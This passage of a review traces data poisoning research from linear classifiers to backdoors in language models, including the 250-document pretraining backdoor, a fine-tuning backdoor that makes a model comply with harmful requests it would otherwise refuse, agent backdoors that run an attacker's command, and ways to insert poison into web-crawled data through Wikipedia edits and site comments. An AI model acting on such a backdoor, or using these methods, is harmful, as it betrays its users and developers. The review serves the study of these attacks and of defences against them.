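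Another reason is that a high loss on the training data doesn't necessarily mean a high error on new data. The attack by Steinhardt and colleagues maximises training loss and worked well against linear classifiers. When Lu and colleagues adapted it to the convolutional network, the network's accuracy rose slightly. A flexible network can probably fit the poisoned images without changing how it classifies ordinary ones.

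### Models that poisoning can't produce

Better search methods might not be enough, because a small amount of poisoned data may be unable to produce some models. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) first compared poisoning with overwriting a network's weights directly. TGDA had changed the convolutional network's weights by 74 per cent, relative to their size, and reduced its accuracy by 1.11 percentage points. Overwriting the weights directly, and changing them by only 50 per cent, reduced accuracy by almost 25 points. Much less accurate networks therefore exist near the original, but training on the poisoned data didn't produce them.

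They then proved how much poison an attacker needs to make training produce a particular model. Training ends when the gradients from all the examples cancel out, so the attacker must add examples that cancel the gradients of the honest ones. For the hinge loss of a linear classifier f(x) = w·x, the part of an example's gradient that matters here is

w·∇ℓ = −y f(x) if y f(x) < 1, and 0 if y f(x) > 1.

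This can be arbitrarily large and positive, but never less than −1. Each poisoned example can therefore cancel only a limited amount.

In a simple example, the honest points lie at +1 with positive labels and at −1 with negative labels, and the model is trained without regularisation. The attacker wants to produce the model f(x) = −0.1x, which misclassifies every honest point. For this model, each honest point contributes 0.1 and each poisoned point contributes −1 at best. These contributions must cancel, so the attacker needs at least one poisoned point for every ten honest ones, however the poisoned points are chosen.

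The attacker may not need that exact model, however. The classifier f(x) = −0.02x makes the same mistakes and takes only 2 per cent poison to produce, although the poisoned points must then lie at −50 instead of −10. The poison threshold for one target model is therefore not a safe limit on the error rate. Restricting inputs to between −10 and 10 does give protection in this example, because any model that reverses the labels then requires at least 10 per cent poison.

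Least-squares regression has no such threshold if inputs and target values are unbounded. With 1,000 honest points at x = 1 and y = 1, a single poisoned point at x = 1 and y = −1,000 changes the fitted line from y = x to y = 0.

Above the threshold, Lu and colleagues reach their targets with Gradient Canceling, a refinement of Koh and colleagues' KKT attack. For deep networks, they require only that the gradients cancel at the target model, so training could end at another model where the gradients also cancel.

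### Correct labels and hidden triggers

Clean-label attacks poison the training data with correctly labelled examples, whereas the 2012 attack needed a wrong label. Koh and Liang's attack was an early example, and Shafahi and colleagues developed the idea for neural networks in 2018. Their attack makes a network misclassify one chosen test image. It adds correctly labelled training images from another class, altered slightly so that the network's internal representation of them is similar to that of the chosen image.

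TGDA later used clean labels for the broader goal of raising the overall error. It changes only the images and starts from a generator trained to reproduce real ones, so a person checking the labels would have little reason to reject its images. But it achieved error rates no higher than those in the table.

In 2017, Gu and colleagues demonstrated backdoors in neural networks, a different kind of targeted poisoning that makes a model err on inputs containing a trigger. In an image classifier, the trigger can be a small pattern, and the attacker can cause an error in any image they can add it to. The 2012 attack used no trigger and required nothing more from the attacker after training.

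The closest older equivalent of a backdoor attack is Nelson's pseudospam attack, because the headers that the filter has learned to associate with legitimate mail work much like a trigger. Despite this resemblance, Nelson's attack may have had no influence on the later research.

### From a share of the data to a number of documents

Most of the older research measures an attacker's budget as a share of the data, as Kearns and Li did in 1993 and Kloft and Laskov did for network traffic. Research on language models began the same way. In 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1 per cent of a model's pretraining data, the text from which it first learns.

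Even 0.1 per cent of a large model's training data is a lot of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, therefore tested fixed numbers of poisoned documents. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so larger models received more text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They trained each configuration with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, three times at each number, for a total of 72 models.

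The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although those 250 made up only 0.0035 per cent of the tokens for the smallest model at the standard amount of text and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of the largest model's tokens would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

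In the main experiment, the larger models were also trained on more text. Larger models may learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution of the poison. Two other tests help to separate the effects of model size and amount of text. The 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models gave similar results when the amount of training text varied fourfold. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an existing 8-billion-parameter model, which means they trained it further on a smaller, more specialised data set. Here the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. With between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share.

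The percentage of poisoned data also depends on which examples are counted. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning 2 per cent of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests was enough for a success rate above 90 per cent. Those 90 poisoned examples made up 0.37 per cent of the full set of 24,500.

Anthropic, which took part in the research, restricts the 250-document finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors planted during pretraining would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, and they don't claim that more complex behaviour would need equally few documents.

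### Why the older bounds still hold

A bound stated as a share and an attack that needs a fixed number of documents may seem incompatible. A small SVM shows how both can be right. Take N positive points at +1 and N negative points at −1, and add a second feature z, which is 1 if a trigger is present and 0 otherwise. None of the honest points has the trigger. The attacker adds two points at +1 with the trigger and a negative label. With C = 1, the SVM learns

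f(x, z) = x − 2z.

It classifies every honest point correctly, but adding the trigger to a positive point changes f from 1 to −1. The solution is the same for any N of 3 or more, so two poisoned points are enough whether there are six honest points or six million. The honest points never contain the trigger, so adding more of them doesn't correct its weight.

Without the trigger, the same two points have no effect on the classifier. To make it misclassify points at +1, the attacker would need N mislabelled points there, one for each correctly labelled point. That number grows with the data set, so it is natural to measure it as a share of the data set.

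Kearns and Li's limit applies to the overall error rate. A backdoor whose trigger never occurs in honest data doesn't raise that rate, so the limit doesn't rule it out. Steinhardt and colleagues' certificates also cover only average error. Kloft and Laskov's attacker has to keep the centre of the data away from its honest position while honest traffic constantly arrives.

The SVM example doesn't explain why the number of poisoned examples needed to attack a language model stays nearly constant as the training set grows. Even for the SVM, the number depends on regularisation, since the attacker needs 2/C poisoned points to move a triggered point all the way to the margin. If the operator sets C in inverse proportion to the size of the data set, the required number grows in proportion to that size.

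Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how poisoning attacks pursue the older goal of general damage in language models. They measured how much worse a model became at predicting clean text as the poisoned share of the training data, ε, increased. The decline was roughly proportional to ε raised to a fractional power, and the exponent changed with model size and training time.

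A simple theory would predict damage proportional to ε², so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. Poisoning moves the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε, by the same inverse-Hessian formula as before. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so this small move raises it only in proportion to ε².

Halder and colleagues prove that a fractional power requires some departure from this smooth behaviour, and they suggest that rare but important examples in the data could be responsible. In a simplified regression model, the power also depends on how much data there is per parameter. For one setting of the model, it is 0.67 if the number of parameters grows in step with the data and 1.5 if data are plentiful. Cutting the poison to a tenth would then reduce the damage by a factor of about 5 or 32, respectively. Halder and colleagues present the extension to real language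 models as a hypothesis. Their measurements concern general quality and larger shares of poison, so they don't contradict the result for backdoors.

### Tests of the count in 2026

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), a different research group, provide data for a partial check in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They tried to make models favour one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, without any trigger. They report poison as a share of tokens, but their larger models trained on more text, at about 40 tokens per parameter. These figures give the amount of poisoned text each model received, so models that received similar amounts can be compared. The table shows how many percentage points each model's preference shifted towards the favoured company before fine-tuning.

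| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model and share of poison | Shift | Larger model and share of poison | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.3 million | 65 million parameters, 0.01% | 9.5 | 709 million parameters, 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 million | 150 million parameters, 0.01% | 16.0 | 1.3 billion parameters, 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 2.6 to 2.8 million | 65 million parameters, 0.1% | 18.6 | 709 million parameters, 0.01% | 17.6 |
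| 5 to 6 million | 150 million parameters, 0.1% | 20.1 | 1.3 billion parameters, 0.01% | 18.7 |

In three of the four pairs, the shifts differ by less than two points even though the share of poison differs tenfold. This supports the view that the amount of poison matters more than its share, and extends that view to an attack without a trigger. The evidence is weak because the effect levels off at around 20 points and each score uses only 20 test prompts per pair of companies.

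Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more complex behaviour. Their backdoor makes an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer) run a command the attacker chose. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent was poison, and then put them through three stages of clean training to turn them into agents.

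The backdoor survived. When the trigger was one that can occur naturally in a user's request, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of the test prompts. The figure was 10.5 per cent when the trigger was a rare string, and 1.4 per cent in a single run with the rare string and the poison reduced to 2,500 documents.

That is ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed, for a much weaker effect. But the documents were shorter, and the total of about 500,000 poisoned tokens is close to the 420,000 in the earlier experiment. The result suggests that 250 documents won't be enough for every kind of backdoor. It doesn't show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters, because the total amount of training data stayed the same, so both fell together. It also isn't an independent replication, since Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini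 co-wrote both papers. Hu and colleagues also cite the 2025 experiments as showing that backdoors survive later training, but Souly and colleagues say they didn't test this.

The two 2026 studies found opposite effects of model size on persistence. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, success with the natural trigger rose from 13.1 per cent for the smallest model to 92.7 per cent for the largest. Graf and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning removed more of the poison's effect in larger models. At 0.1 per cent poison, their smallest model kept 7.4 points of an 18.6-point shift, and their largest kept 2.6 points of a 19.0-point shift. The trigger may explain the difference. Ordinary training conversations can correct a general preference, but they contain few if any examples of what the model should do when it sees the trigger. Nobody has tested this explanation by running both attacks on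 the same models.

Halder et al. cite the 2012 SVM paper as early work on poisoning, but Souly et al., Graf et al. and Hu et al. don't cite it. For backdoors, Souly et al. and Hu et al. cite a 2017 paper on deep learning by Chen et al. The 2012 paper's direct influence is therefore much easier to trace in research on image classifiers than in these studies of language models.

### The web as a stream of training data

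Developers collect much of their pretraining text from the public web, which anyone can add to. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argued that an attacker could exploit this by buying expired web domains that data sets refer to, or by editing Wikipedia. Data sets use periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, so a false edit only has to be online when a snapshot is taken.

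Souly and colleagues report the 2023 estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, and say this would poison about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a large public training set. For that to be true, Wikipedia would have to make up about 4 per cent of Dolma. Graf and colleagues put its share at only 0.067 per cent of the documents in a later version, Dolma 3. The versions and units differ, but the 0.27 per cent figure needs checking. If Wikipedia made up 0.067 per cent of the text, altering 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia would poison about 0.004 per cent of the data, still about 27 times the share poisoned in the successful attack on the 13-billion-parameter model.

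Graf and colleagues looked beyond Wikipedia, at websites that let visitors post comments. They found comments on 3.4 per cent of a sample of 181,857 web pages. In a simulation, 71.9 per cent of inserted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those pages then passed the filters that developers use to select training data. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.13 per cent chance that text aimed at a random page would end up in the training set. At that rate, an attacker would have to target about 190,000 pages to reach 250 training documents.

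This estimate is uncertain in both directions. The researchers didn't post anything on real websites, where moderators and spam filters would stop some comments. Other developers may also filter their data differently. The target of 250 comes from documents averaging 1,680 tokens, whereas the simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, so a comparable effect could require many more comments.

Repeated collection from the web resembles the older case of a spam filter that retrains every week, because an attacker can add more text before each new crawl. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing successive crawls of a page and treating newly added comments with more suspicion, which is similar to the time-based defence by Wang and Feizi. But an attacker gets much less feedback from a crawl than from a data stream. The attackers studied by Zhang, Zhu and Lessard could observe the model after every example,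 while someone who posts a comment may wait months for a model that might never have trained on that comment.

The order of the data can also matter within a single training run. Souly and colleagues planted a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, and then continued training on clean text. The backdoor gradually became less reliable, as an early error fades in a learner that keeps adapting. How fast it faded depended on how the poisoned examples had been distributed, but the researchers drew no general rule because they had only three such comparisons. All these experiments used text collected in advance. A model that trained continuously on live data would give an attacker more chances to renew a fading backdoor.
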